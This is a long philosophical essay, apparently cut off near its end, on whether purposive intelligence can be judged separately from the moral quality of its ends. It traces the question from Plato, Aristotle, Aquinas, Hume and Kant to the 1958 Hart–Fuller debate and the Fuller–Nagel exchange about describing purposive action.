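# Whether purposive intelligence can be judged apart from the moral quality of its ends

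## What is being asked, and what philosophers said before 1958

Purposive intelligence is skill in achieving one's aims. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether we can judge that skill without also judging the aims. Some hold that skill and goodness are separate, so a person may have either without the other. Others hold that pursuing something evil is itself a sign of some defect of intelligence or reason. The dispute began in Greek ethics, entered the philosophy of law in the 1950s, and has returned in research on artificial intelligence.

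Suppose a man who hates his brother studies poisons, works out a dose, waits until the brother is already ill, and kills him. A neighbour who hates his own brother just as much buys the wrong substance, uses too little of it, and goes to prison while the brother recovers. Almost anyone would agree that the first man was the better poisoner. People disagree about what kind of praise that is. Kant used the example of a poisoner to address this question in 1785, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used another in 1958.

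Both men act purposively, meaning that they act for the sake of an end and their conduct can be criticised as a good or bad way of reaching it. A sneeze has effects but is not purposive. An end, or final goal, is what an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The man in the example kills from hatred, not for an inheritance, so that the killing is itself his end. A poisoner who wants money for a quiet old age has an ordinary end and has chosen a wicked means to it, so an objection to his ends would be misplaced. Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing and carrying out effective means to whatever ends one has. An agent can lack it by being wrong about causes, as the neighbour is, or by knowing what would work and failing to do it.

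The successful poisoner raises three questions. The possibility question is whether an agent can be highly competent and have evil ends. If the story is believable, the answer seems to be yes. The tendency question is whether competence, coherence or the duty to explain oneself makes good ends more likely. A single poisoner is no evidence either way, since a tendency can hold across many people and fail in one. The assessment question is whether an observer can judge competence without judging the end it serves. This depends on what the observer is doing when he says that the poisoner chose his dose well, and whether saying so already involves some view about killing.

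An answer to one of these questions leaves the others mostly open. Someone who grants that the poisoner exists may still think him rare, because people who plan carefully and have to justify their plans to others usually drop the worst ones. Someone who thinks competent people are nearly always good may still grade competence separately, just as a vet can listen to an animal's heart without forming a view of its kidneys, though every animal with a heart has kidneys. One can also accept that the poisoner exists but refuse to call him intelligent, because the word implies approval. The questions are firmly linked only at the extreme. If no highly competent agent could have evil ends, competence would guarantee good ends, which is the strongest possible answer to the tendency question. And if the reason were that "competent" partly means "having good ends", nobody could apply the word without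 judging the end. So when an older author denies that wisdom and wickedness can go together, it is worth checking whether the denial rests on the meaning of a word or on a belief about people.

### Thieves who keep faith with one another

In the first book of the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in 1930 for *Plato in Twelve Volumes*), Plato argues that complete injustice destroys the power to act. Socrates is debating Thrasymachus, a sophist who thinks that the unjust live better than the just. Thrasymachus also calls the unjust intelligent and good, provided that they are capable of complete injustice and can bring whole cities under their control. He regards ordinary purse-snatchers as too petty to count.

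Socrates first tries an analogy with the crafts. The unjust man wants to outdo everybody, while the just man wants to outdo only the unjust. A musician tuning a lyre tries to outdo only people who lack his craft, not other musicians, and the same is true of a physician prescribing a diet. So the just man resembles the expert, the unjust man resembles the ignorant, and Thrasymachus concedes that injustice is ignorance. Shorey thought the conclusion sound, but in his notes he called the argument a verbal fallacy. The Greek verb for "outdo" covers both taking more than one's share and going beyond the right measure, and Socrates shifts from one sense to the other. The poisoner shows the problem, because he takes far more than his share from his brother but does not want to exceed the right dose, and in that respect he resembles the physician.

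The stronger argument begins at 351c, where Socrates asks whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could accomplish anything together if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus agrees that it could not. Socrates replies that injustice breeds faction and hatred wherever it occurs, whether in a city, a family or a camp, between two people, or within one person, whom it sets at odds with himself. He concludes that when wicked men have managed to act together, they must have had enough justice among them to keep from wronging each other while they wronged their victims. They were only "half corrupted", he says, because completely unjust people cannot act effectively at all.

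This answers the possibility question with a no, but with a very large exception. Complete injustice makes effective action impossible, but partial injustice does not, as the thieves show. What the argument shows about ends depends on what kind of justice the thieves retain. If their loyalty to one another made their aims partly good, the argument would show that effective evil always relies on good ends. But Socrates' description requires only that the thieves refrain from cheating one another and that each can count on the others to do the same. Their end throughout is to take other people's property.

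Later readers noticed this. Shorey's notes quote John Locke, who said that thieves keep faith within their own communities as "rules of convenience", and Leslie Stephen, the Victorian moralist, who called a thief's loyalty to his gang a spurious or class morality. Plato supplied material for the same objection. At the start of the second book, Glaucon complains that Thrasymachus gave up too soon, and renews his case with a theory of the origin of justice. People would like to do wrong with impunity but fear being wronged even more, so those who lack the power to do wrong without suffering it agree to a compact that rules out both. Anyone strong enough to do without the compact would be mad to join it. On that theory, honour among thieves is a small compact of the same kind, and it shows that the thieves need one another but not that there is anything good in what they want.

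Glaucon also proposes a way to tell the difference, which is to give a man the power to do whatever he pleases and see where his desires take him. His example is a ring of invisibility found by a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges the Lydian. The equivalent in the gang is a thief alone with the whole haul who knows that nobody will ever find out what he does. If he takes it all, his earlier honesty was only reliable cooperation. If he still divides it fairly, he cares about his comrades for their own sake, and it would be wrong to say that he has no good ends. But his fairness to them does not help the victims, since a gang of devoted friends can rob a village more thoroughly than a gang whose members watch each other all night. The thieves argument therefore limits one peculiar end, that of wronging everybody including one's accomplices. It gives people who need help a reason to keep some rules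 among themselves, but not a reason to extend those rules to outsiders.

The poisoner also works alone. Socrates' argument covers him only if what is true of a group is also true of an individual, and that step is the weakest part of the argument. Socrates asks whether injustice keeps its power when it arises in one man. Thrasymachus, who has already said he will nod along as one does to old wives telling tales, replies "Have it that it keeps it". Shorey observes that Plato regularly treats a person as a set of warring members, so being an enemy to oneself was more than a metaphor for him. The Stoic Chrysippus thought the idea of wronging oneself absurd. A man torn between several hatreds may well be unable to act, but a man with one settled hatred is not obviously divided, and nothing in the first book shows that evil ends conflict with each other more than good ones do.

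Socrates closes the first book by arguing that an unjust soul must deliberate and manage badly. Everything with a function, he says, has an excellence that enables it to perform that function well, as sight does for the eyes. The soul's functions include management, rule and deliberation, and its excellence is justice. If the argument worked, judging someone's deliberation would already mean judging his justice. But the premise that justice is the soul's excellence comes from the analogy with the crafts, and has the same defect. A pruning-knife, one of Socrates' own examples, cuts well because it is sharp, whether it is used in one's own vineyard or a neighbour's.

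### Erring on purpose

In another dialogue, the *Hippias Minor*, Plato follows the separation of skill from goodness to a conclusion that neither speaker accepts. Starting from Homer, Socrates argues that people who lie on purpose are better than people who say false things unwillingly, which would make Odysseus better than Achilles. Hippias, a sophist, raises the common-sense objection that ignorance is an excuse and that the laws are far more severe on those who do evil voluntarily.

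Socrates replies with a long series of cases. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who cannot go faster, and the same holds for a wrestler who lets himself be thrown and a singer who deliberately goes out of tune. One would rather have feet that limp at will than feet that limp involuntarily. An archer who misses on purpose has the better mind for archery, and a doctor who harms a patient's body on purpose has the more scientific mind for medicine. Hippias assents to all this, sometimes adding a cautious "in the case of archery". He balks only when Socrates asks whether the mind as a whole will also be better if it does evil voluntarily.

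Socrates then gives another argument for the same point. Justice, he says, must be a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both, so the more powerful and wiser soul is more just. That soul is also better able to do either fine or disgraceful things, and when it does injustice, it does so voluntarily. Since the good man is the man with the good soul, whoever does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", can only be the good man. Hippias says he cannot accept this conclusion, and Socrates says he cannot either.

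The individual cases are strong evidence on the assessment question. People rank the archer who misses deliberately above the bad shot, and they can do so without asking why he missed. The ranking depends on his ability to produce either result, because skill at archery is control over the outcome. The examples also contain an ambiguity that matters later. The doctor who kills on purpose has failed by the standard of medicine, whose end is health, but has succeeded by his own. "He did it well" and "he did it badly" are both true of him, measured against different ends. An observer who says either must have some end in view, though he need not approve of it.

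The weak point is the step from being better at something to being a better person. It works only if justice is an ability like archery, which a person can choose to use well or badly. If justice includes what a person is disposed to choose, a man who can do wrong but never wants to is more just than one who can and does, and the paradox disappears. Konstantinos Stefou reads the dialogue this way in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, arguing that it reaches a definite conclusion, that the just man refuses to do injustice precisely because he does not wish to. The proviso "if there be such a man" also allows a more drastic reply. According to a principle often attributed to Socrates, nobody does wrong willingly, so the competent wrongdoer of the argument would be impossible. The poisoner's careful preparations make this hard to believe without a special account of what "willingly"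 means.

Aristotle resolved the difficulty in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* by distinguishing practical wisdom from art. In an art, he wrote, someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly, but in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, the reverse is true. A grammarian who makes a deliberate mistake is still a good grammarian, but someone who deliberately acts badly does not show practical wisdom by being able to act well.

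The sentence rests on a distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom that the rest of the debate keeps returning to. For Aristotle, cleverness is the ability to do the things that lead to whatever goal one has set, and to reach it. He praises it when the goal is noble and calls it "mere smartness", in W. D. Ross's translation, when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it is skill in deliberation that also includes having good ends. The successful poisoner is clever but has no practical wisdom, and Aristotle thinks he could not acquire any unless he changed.

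Aristotle reasons that a person working out what to do starts from a premise of the form "since the end, that is, what is best, is such and such", and proceeds from there to the action. Only a good person sees what belongs in that premise, because wickedness distorts the view of it. Aristotle says in chapter 5 that pleasure and pain do not ruin every judgment. A dissolute man can still know about the angles of a triangle, but he no longer sees what he ought to be acting for. This is a claim about people as well as about words. It implies, though Aristotle does not say so, that vice need not damage any of the abilities that make the poisoner effective.

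On the possibility question, then, Aristotle holds that wickedness can accompany cleverness but not practical wisdom. His answer on assessment follows the same division, most clearly in chapter 9, where he considers a bad man who reaches by calculation exactly what he set out to get. Such a man, Aristotle writes, will have deliberated correctly and will have got himself a great evil. Aristotle does not call this "excellence in deliberation", a term he reserves for the correctness that attains what is good, but he had to judge the calculation separately to describe the case. He says little about tendency. He does not claim that cleverness makes people better, and he compares natural good qualities without reason to a strong body that moves without sight and falls harder for it, which suggests that abilities of any kind can do damage without the right guidance.

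The obvious objection is that Aristotle makes it true by definition that no wicked person has practical wisdom, if the term just means cleverness plus good ends. Aristotle can reply that he is describing a kind of knowledge and that the wicked man gets something wrong. The reply holds only if there is a truth about the best end for human beings that good character enables people to see. A reader who doubts this will see practical wisdom as only cleverness plus the observer's approval. Aristotle's descriptions of practical wisdom also imply different answers to whether the wicked man's fault is a fault of intelligence. In chapters 12 and 13 he says that virtue sets the right target and practical wisdom finds the means. If that is all practical wisdom does, it looks much like cleverness, and the goodness comes entirely from character. But at the end of chapter 9 he describes practical wisdom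 as itself a true grasp of the end.

Thomas Aquinas divided Aristotle's distinction into finer categories in the thirteenth century. *Aquinas on good sense* proposes Jane Austen's phrase "good sense" as the nearest English equivalent of his term *prudentia*, which has little to do with caution. In the *Summa Theologiae* he asks *Whether prudence can be in sinners?* and begins, as his method requires, with objections to his own view. They include Christ's statement in Luke's gospel that the children of this world are more prudent in their generation than the children of light, and the observation that many sinners deliberate well.

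His answer is that people use the word for different things. False prudence belongs to someone who arranges matters well for an evil end. People speak of "a good robber", and may speak of a prudent one, because he devises fitting ways of committing robbery, but the word applies to him only by likeness. Perfect prudence deliberates, judges and commands rightly with a view to the good end of a whole life, and no sinner has it. Between these Aquinas places a prudence that is genuine but incomplete. A merchant or a ship's captain who finds fitting ways to a good but limited end has it, and he may be a good man or a wicked one. (Someone who judges rightly about life as a whole and then fails to act on it also has a true but imperfect prudence, and Aquinas assigns that failing to the wicked.)

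Aquinas's example of the captain improves on Aristotle's scheme, because most competence is like the captain's. An adulterer who brings his ship safely through a storm has shown true prudence in sailing, and his adultery does not reduce it. Aquinas's classification of the robber is harder to defend. He calls the robber prudent "by way of similarity", but the similarity is that the robber, like the captain, devises fitting ways to his end, and Aquinas describes both in the same language. He adds that sinners can take good counsel for an evil end, and he calls the ability involved cleverness, which may serve good or evil, unlike cunning, which serves only evil. So Aquinas judges the fitness of the robber's means independently of the robbery, though he refuses to call the robber truly prudent.

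Aquinas also holds that the robber pursues an end that seems good but is not, so he is mistaken about what is good and does not pursue evil as evil. Aquinas may well be right about most robbers. His thesis fits the poisoner less easily, since it would need to explain what looks good to a man who wants his brother dead and expects to gain nothing from it. In any case, the thesis limits how an agent can see his ends, but it does not rule out pursuing terrible ends competently.

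### Reason without ends of its own

Aristotle and Aquinas thought that a wicked person gets something wrong about the end. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), denied that there is anything about the end to get wrong. He argues that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects from experience, and that neither kind moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and if he didn't care about the debt, the arithmetic would not move him to act. Since reason by itself produces no impulse, it cannot oppose one either. Hume concludes that the supposed struggle between reason and passion is a struggle between passions, and that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

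Hume also argues that only something that represents the world can be contrary to reason, because to be contrary to reason is to be false. A passion, he says, represents nothing; when he is angry he has no more reference to any other object than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion can therefore count as unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then the fault lies in the judgment and not in the passion. So Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. The second example shows that he is not defending selfishness, since extreme generosity is no more open to rational criticism.

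By this standard, the neighbour who bought the wrong substance made an error of reason and the successful poisoner did not. So on assessment Hume's answer is an unqualified yes, at least when the quality being assessed is reason. On possibility, he holds that reason excludes no end, however monstrous. It does not follow that people have such ends, or that they are blameless if they do. Hume expected people to be benevolent and kind to children by nature, and he explained moral condemnation by sentiment. He also explains why reasonable people are commonly thought to be better people. Some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason, and a person whose calm passions prevail over the violent ones is usually said to have strength of mind. If the calm passion is benevolence, strength of mind will look like a tendency of reason towards good. But Hume counts resentment as a calm passion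 too, so a poisoner who has quietly resented his brother for twenty years would also have strength of mind.

Hume's doubtful premise is that passions represent nothing. Anger, unlike being five feet tall, is normally directed at somebody for something. Hume partly admits this when he allows that passions rest on beliefs about what exists. If the brother never committed the injury that the poisoner resents, the hatred is open to rational criticism, though only on factual grounds. Hume's account also has a gap concerning means, because both of his kinds of unreasonableness involve a false judgment. He therefore cannot call someone unreasonable who wants an end, knows exactly what it requires and does not bother to do it, although most people would count this as a plain failure of instrumental rationality. Later Kantians have emphasized this problem.

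In his 1785 work *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (Thomas Abbott's translation), Kant states that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason decides his conduct. He regarded this as analytically true, because willing a result as one's own doing already includes willing the steps that produce it. Finding those steps is a matter for science or mathematics. Hypothetical imperatives tell a person what to do if he has a certain end. Kant calls those that serve merely possible ends imperatives of skill.

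For Kant, an imperative of skill tells one what to do to attain an end, whether or not the end is rational and good. He says that a physician's precepts for curing a patient and a poisoner's for ensuring a death are "of equal value" in that each achieves its purpose perfectly. He adds that parents, who cannot know what ends their children will have, are so anxious to have them taught skills for all sorts of ends that they commonly neglect to form the children's judgment about which ends are worth having.

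Kant agrees with Hume about how to assess skill but disagrees with him about reason. Besides imperatives of skill and counsels of prudence, which concern a person's own happiness, Kant recognises a categorical imperative that applies whatever a person wants. The poisoner acts with perfect skill but still violates reason. On this view, whether he is rational depends on which requirement of reason is meant. How far we can rely on the categorical imperative depends on whether Kant can show that it exists, and he says that no example could prove it, because a person who seems to obey it may be acting from some hidden fear or interest.

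Kant has no trouble with the possibility question. The first section of *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* opens with the claim that only a good will is good without limitation. He says that understanding, wit and judgment can become extremely evil when the will that uses them is not good, and that cold-bloodedness makes a villain more dangerous and more abominable. He also says that some qualities are conducive to a good will and make its work easier, and that moderation, self-control and sober reflection seem to be part of a person's inner worth. This is a small concession to a tendency, but he takes most of it back at once, since the same qualities serve the villain.

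The comparison between physician and poisoner is narrower than its later use suggests. Kant compares precepts whose ends are already fixed, the patient's recovery and the victim's death. Anyone can tell whether such an end has been achieved, so the poisoner's choice of means is easy to judge. People deliberating seldom have such a definite end. Kant saw this difficulty in the case of happiness. Everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can say definitely and consistently what he really wants. Riches may bring anxiety and envy, and a long life may turn out to be a long misery, so the rules of prudence can only be advice. When an end is this indefinite, much of the deliberation is working out what would count as reaching it, and an observer has no fixed target against which to judge the choice of means.

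## Hart and Fuller in 1958: intelligent decisions in the service of evil

Legal philosophers came to the poisoner through an argument about how judges decide unclear cases. Hart (1958) published his April 1957 Harvard lecture as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* in the *Harvard Law Review*, and Fuller (1958) replied in the same issue with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. H. L. A. Hart was Professor of Jurisprudence at Oxford and had been a barrister and a wartime counter-espionage officer. Lon Fuller held the chair of general jurisprudence at Harvard, had studied economics before law, and arbitrated labour disputes. Lacey (2008), in *Out of the ‘Witches’ Cauldron’?*, repeats a philosopher's recollection that Fuller paced the back of the lecture room "like a hungry lion" and later demanded a right of reply.

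Hart was defending legal positivism, by which he meant the doctrine that whether a rule is law is a separate question from whether it is good law. He took it from Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, English utilitarians who wanted to reform the law. Austin wrote, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another." Unless a constitution or statute makes morality a condition of validity, an evil rule can therefore be valid law and an excellent rule can fail to be law. Bentham thought both anarchists and reactionaries confused the two questions. The anarchist concludes that a rule is not law, and that he may ignore it, because it ought not to be law, while the reactionary concludes that a rule is as it ought to be because it is law.

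Rules that are unclear at the edges make it harder to separate law from morals. Hart's example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park, which plainly keeps out cars. The word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the rule also keeps out roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane, so a judge has to decide. To decide reasonably, he needs some idea of what the rule ought to cover, and this can easily be taken for a moral judgment. Critics of positivism contrasted him with the "formalist" judge, who picks out a few features of the standard case and applies them whatever the consequences. If a formalist decides that a vehicle is anything that travels on land, carries a person and propels itself, he has to keep out a child's electric car and let in bicycles. Such mechanical decisions seem bad because the judge ignores what the law ought to be, which may suggest that law and morals meet whenever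 judges decide well.

### The second dose and the Nazi court

Hart points out that a critic who calls a mechanical decision bad law has already accepted that it is law. To show that law and morals are connected, the critic has to claim that the aims guiding a sensible judge are already part of the law for him to discover. Hart argues that even this would not connect them, because the opposite of a mechanical decision is one made intelligently for some purpose, and the purpose need not be moral.

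Hart thinks people overlook this because they take the word "ought" to be about morality, when it only shows that the speaker has some standard of criticism in mind. "You ought not to lie" may well express a moral judgment, but a poisoner whose victim has survived may also say "I ought to have given her a second dose."

Kant had compared instructions for killing with instructions for curing. Hart's poisoner has tried to kill and failed, which makes him a better example of how people use the word "ought". When he says he ought to have given a second dose, he is seriously criticising his own conduct by a standard he did not meet, and he knows what to do differently next time. Nobody who heard him would think that he regretted the attempt, or that he believed morality required the second dose.

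We learn less about observers from the example, because the poisoner is speaking as someone who wants the victim dead. A policeman reading his diary could agree that one dose was too few. But he would hardly say "yes, you ought to have given her two" without adding "if you meant to kill her", since he would otherwise seem to share the poisoner's aim. Hart says that we may call a decision "as it ought to be" and mean only that it advanced "some accepted purpose or policy", but he does not say who must accept the purpose. If the speaker must, his verdict is not neutral about the end, although his reasons for accepting it need not be moral. If the poisoner's acceptance is enough, the policeman can judge the poisoner's skill while detesting his aim, and the answer to the assessment question is yes.

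Hart then turns to judges and considers sentencing, the task in which moral judgment seems hardest to do without. In an ordinary criminal case, the judge has to protect the public, avoid causing too much misery, and help the offender lead a better life and regain a place in society. Weighing these claims is perplexing, and very different from reading a penalty off a list. The judge's moral judgment seems to be what makes the decision intelligent.

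Hart considers a Nazi court that is sentencing a man for criticising the regime and considers only what will keep the tyranny effective. The judge asks which sentence would terrify the public while keeping the prisoner's family and friends in suspense, so that both hope and fear make them submissive. A judge with a fixed list of penalties would not ask this. If the list prescribed death for every critic, the families would have no hope left for the regime to exploit. Hart says that the court treats the prisoner simply as an object to be used, but that its decision is still intelligent and purposive rather than mechanical. The contrast between intelligent and mechanical decisions therefore exists even within a system devoted to the most evil aims, so critics cannot use it to show that law and morals are joined.

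Hart wrote that the choice of sentence "might" be guided in this way. He only needed the case to be conceivable and was not reporting what Nazi courts did, a subject that later writers examined closely. His example adds a little to the evidence on the possibility question because a court decides many cases and its officials have to cooperate, whereas the poisoner acts alone and wants one death. Plato's example of the thieves had already suggested that people can cooperate well for a bad end.

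The court's aim is also less definite than the poisoner's. Two loyal Nazi officials could disagree about whether harsh sentences strengthened the regime or provoked resistance. Hart makes a sentence easier to judge by breaking the aim down into terror and suspense, since an observer could tell roughly whether the sentence had produced those. The observer would find it much harder to tell whether it had served the tyranny in the long run. But an ordinary judge has the same difficulty telling whether a decision has served "a better life", so the problem is not peculiar to evil aims.

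Hart expected many philosophers to object to calling the Nazi decision intelligent, because a whole tradition has tried to show that behaviour is not truly rational unless it conforms to moral aims and principles. He names no one, but Kant's categorical imperative and Aristotle's practical wisdom both fit the description. He does not try to refute the tradition, and offers his example "at least as a warning" that the faults of formalism do not by themselves prove positivism false. This modest conclusion seems right. Those faults show that judges should decide with a purpose in mind, but bringing in morality requires a separate argument that only moral purposes make a decision rational. Aristotle could have accepted Hart's example, since he himself described a bad man who calculates correctly and gets himself a great evil.

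In the last part of the lecture, Hart supposes for the sake of argument that moral judgments are as open to rational defence as any others. He says that one could then demonstrate that a law was iniquitous, but this would not show that it was not law. His argument therefore does not rely on Hume's view that we cannot judge ends by reason. Similarly, a proof that murder is wrong would not show that the poisoner was mistaken about the dose. So an observer can judge means separately from ends even if he believes that there are truths about which ends are good.

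Hart did allow that law has some connection with justice. Anyone who applies a general rule has to treat like cases alike, which is an essential part of justice. He therefore denied that law is morally "utterly neutral". But this consistency does little to exclude evil ends. Hart thought that officials might apply hideously oppressive laws with "the most pedantic impartiality", and that a legal system might leave a large slave population without any protection from violence and theft.

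### Fuller's belief

Fuller took these examples as a practical warning that judges who felt freer to bring morality into the law might bring in an "immoral morality", and that in an evil society they would fill the gaps in statutes with whatever iniquity suited the occasion. Fuller said he might have misunderstood Hart's point because Hart had made it obliquely. He did partly misunderstand it, since Hart was mainly discussing what follows logically from the fact that judges decide with a purpose, and Fuller replied with a view about what judges would probably do.

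Fuller thought Hart was taking it for granted that wicked aims can be just as coherent as good ones and have just as much inner logic, and he refused to accept this. He believed that "coherence and goodness have more affinity than coherence and evil" (the affinity claim). He also believed that having to explain and justify decisions will generally pull them towards goodness, "by whatever standards of ultimate goodness there are". He applied both beliefs to the common law, the body of rules that English and American judges build up from case to case. Lawyers had long said that the common law works itself pure, and Fuller found it incongruous to imagine it working itself towards "a more perfect realization of iniquity".

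Fuller admitted that he was raising, "or perhaps dodging", some of the hardest problems about moral knowledge, and said that he had to rest his claim on "the assertion of a belief that may seem naive". He ended in 1958 by saying that the subject deserved more careful exploration than he or Hart had given it, and he defended the claim again in the 1960s.

Elsewhere in the article, Fuller expressed similar confidence about constitutions. He advised drafters to pursue substantive aims through procedure where they can, because people who have to act in the right way "will generally do the right things". Lacey argues that Fuller's most original work was on legal processes, such as which disputes suit a court and which suit an arbitrator or a mediator, and that debating on Hart's philosophical terms led him to generalise incautiously. Fuller's remark about explaining and justifying decisions is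 easier to believe as a view about procedure than about the inner logic of good and evil.

Hart did not need the assumption that Fuller attributed to him. He needed only one evil aim coherent enough for a judge to use in choosing between sentences, even if most evil programmes collapsed in confusion. His example does not refute Fuller either, because Fuller's words "more affinity" and "generally" allow for exceptions. Hart had addressed the possibility and assessment questions, and Fuller had answered the tendency question.

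Hart and Fuller disagree more directly about what happens over a long series of cases. Fuller had emphasised the experience of a judge who sees that a new case belongs under an old rule and feels that he is recognising what the rule was for all along, not making a choice. Hart thought this experience rare in law, but said that people interpreting "some hideously immoral code of oppression" could have it too. They might know perfectly well that the code was immoral and still see what its "spirit" required in a case that nobody had foreseen. If this happened often enough, the code would work itself pure towards iniquity, which Fuller thought impossible.

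Neither man gives a historical example of such a code or shows that there could not be one. Fuller's phrase does not settle the matter either. He traces it in a footnote to a lawyer's argument of 1744 that the common law "works itself pure by rules drawn from the fountain of justice". Law naturally becomes more just as judges refine it if they draw their rules from justice, but it need not if they draw them from a doctrine of racial supremacy.

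One of Fuller's examples counts against him here. He imagines a judge who has to follow a higher court's precedents but finds the morality behind them abhorrent. If the judge did not resign, Fuller says, he might be driven to apply the precedents in a wooden and literal way, because he could not understand the philosophy behind them. But if the precedents have a philosophy behind them, the higher court presumably understands it and can extend them intelligently to new cases, as Hart supposed.

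We can generally tell what an evil aim requires without any sympathy for it, though the same example raises a doubt about this. Some sympathy may be necessary where the aim is strange or obscure. But a counter-espionage officer, as Hart had been, has to work out what an enemy's plan requires next, and he can do so without wanting the plan to succeed.

Fuller also imagines himself and Hart living in a country whose morality they think thoroughly evil and whose people detest their beliefs. They would fear that officials might covertly manipulate the law against them, but they might still feel that the law was their safest refuge. Fuller suggests this is because even the most perverted regimes show "a certain hesitancy" about writing cruelty and intolerance into law. He thinks they hesitate because people identify law with those moral demands that nobody need be ashamed to profess.

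The hesitation might be genuine but protect nobody. Fuller himself reports that when legal forms became inconvenient, the Nazis bypassed them and acted "through the party in the streets". Rulers who are ashamed to put an atrocity in a statute can order it privately, and doing so does not improve their aims. The Nazis were not always ashamed, either. Fuller prints part of a 1938 statute that openly prescribed death for publicly trying to break the people's will to resist their enemies.

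Fuller offers better evidence later in the article. He says that respect for legal form decayed most in the branches of Nazi law with the most odious ends, while ordinary private law suffered much less, and he suspects that this was more than an accident. If the observation is accurate, it suggests that careful legality and wicked ends do not go together easily. But it concerns respect for procedure, not the coherence of the aims themselves, and a regime with coherent aims might drop procedures because they slowed it down.

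### What coherence could mean

Fuller never defines coherence in the article, and on one reading his claim that coherence has an affinity with goodness is trivial. If aims count as coherent only when they belong to a morally defensible scheme of life, then coherence goes with goodness by definition, and we learn nothing about judges or tyrants. Aristotle faced a similar objection about practical wisdom. Fuller's claim is informative only if we can find out whether a set of aims is coherent before deciding whether the aims are good.

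The simplest test of purposive intelligence is whether someone can pursue all of his aims without one defeating another. The Nazi judge does rather well on this test because, as Hart describes him, he cares only about keeping the regime in power. The ordinary judge is perplexed because he cares about both protecting the public and giving the offender a chance of a better life, and protecting the public may mean ruining that chance.

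Hart makes a related point about a woman who in 1944 denounced her husband to the authorities for insulting Hitler. As he tells it, a West German court convicted her after the war by holding that the Nazi statute she relied on was too unjust to be law. Hart would have preferred an openly retrospective statute, because it would have made plain that punishing her meant sacrificing another precious principle, that people should not be punished for what was legal when they did it. He criticised the "romantic optimism" of supposing that all the values we cherish will fit into a single system. If he was right, decent people often have less consistent aims than fanatics, and anyone who wanted only consistency could get it by giving up all his aims but one. Fuller might answer that a government can't have only one aim, since it wants food and engineers as well as obedience, but that is also true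 of governments with good aims.

Coherence might instead mean that each new decision fits the earlier ones. A judge would find it awkward to reconcile a cruel decision with a large body of humane precedents, and might change his mind, but a merciful decision would be the awkward one if most of the precedents were cruel. Consistency with the past therefore helps whichever side already has more precedents. A lawyer who had worked only in a fairly decent system would usually see it help the decent side, and could easily assume that it does so in every system.

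Fuller describes another kind of coherence when he writes about interpretation. He says a judge should try to make a statute "a coherent, workable whole". He gives the fragment "All improvements must be promptly reported to" and asks what "improvement" means. If the next words are "the head nurse", we think of patients, and if they are "the Town Planning Authority", we think of buildings. In each case we work out what the rule is for and use that to interpret its words. This is a good account of reading a statute, but skilful drafters could make a statute for persecuting a minority just as coherent.

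Fuller's own example supports this. He imagines an absolute, entirely selfish king who is so forgetful that he habitually punishes people who obeyed him and rewards those who did not. Fuller observes that the king will never achieve even his selfish aims until he makes his actions match his words. If the king learns to do this, he will be more coherent, but he may be just as selfish.

Fuller's remarks on reflection suggest a more promising meaning of coherence. He says that when people think over what they are doing, discuss it with others who face the same problem and imagine different cases, they may reach "a clarification of the end itself" and not just a better choice of means. An official who wants to imprison critics might, when asked why, realise that he wanted public order and that the arrests were not producing it. On this account, a person's aims are coherent if he would still hold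 them after explaining what they were for and answering objections. We could test this without first deciding whether the aims were good. People might abandon evil aims more often than good ones under such questioning, since many evil aims rest on false beliefs about the people they harm. But some people would keep them, as when the man who hates his brother reflects for a year and still wants him dead.

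This meaning also connects the affinity claim with the effect of having to justify a decision. If explaining their decisions makes people more coherent, and coherence goes with goodness, then having to explain them should make people better. But people might also behave better merely because they would be embarrassed to defend cruelty in public, whether or not their aims had become more coherent. The effect would then depend on the audience. A judge who has to explain to a ministry that wants terror why his sentences are not frightening enough will get better at terrorising people. If he had to defend the same sentences to a public that disliked cruelty, he might well become more lenient. But the ministry would be holding him to its own standards. Fuller had spoken of whatever standards of ultimate goodness there are, and he does not explain why justifying a decision to other people should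 bring it closer to those.

Fuller also describes a judge whose explanations do not improve him. A judge with an evil aim, he says, would be unlikely to appeal openly to a higher law. He would more probably say that "law is law" and present his decision as something the law demanded. Fuller meant this as a criticism of positivism, because the maxim lets the judge avoid defending the result. But it also limits his own claim about justification. Having to give reasons could be expected to improve a judge's decisions only if he had to defend what the rule does to people, rather than just cite it, and if his listeners objected to cruelty and were free to say so. With those conditions the claim is plausible. One could test it by comparing courts that must defend their results with courts that need only cite a rule, but Fuller did not do so.

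## Fuller and Nagel, 1956 to 1959: can purposive action be described without being evaluated?

Hart thought we could call the Nazi court's sentence intelligent while detesting its purpose. Fuller had already argued that "fact and value merge" whenever we treat what we observe as purposive, which seems to rule this out. He made the argument in *Human Purpose and Natural Law* (Fuller, 1958), a paper he had read to the American Philosophical Association in 1956. If he was right, nobody can even describe the poisoner measuring out his dose without evaluating what he does, and the answer to the assessment question might seem to be no. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, commented on the paper at the same meeting, and they continued the argument in the journal *Natural Law Forum* until 1959.

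### The boy and the clam

Fuller asks us to watch a boy handling a small, grey, roundish object. At first we can't see what connects his movements. Then we realise that the object is a clam and that he is trying to open it. The movements now look like a series of attempts, and we can often predict which of them he will give up. In *The Relation of Philosophy to Jurisprudence* (1958), the legal scholar Joseph Witherspoon, who defended Fuller, has the boy try a wet sponge and a patented clam-opener. Anyone who knows about clams will expect him to abandon the sponge. Fuller imagines the observer thinking "This is bad, it will not last" about one method, and expecting the boy to carry on with a better one. The observer predicts a fact by judging how well each method serves the boy's purpose. Fuller concluded that value is not something an observer adds to a factual description that was already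 complete.

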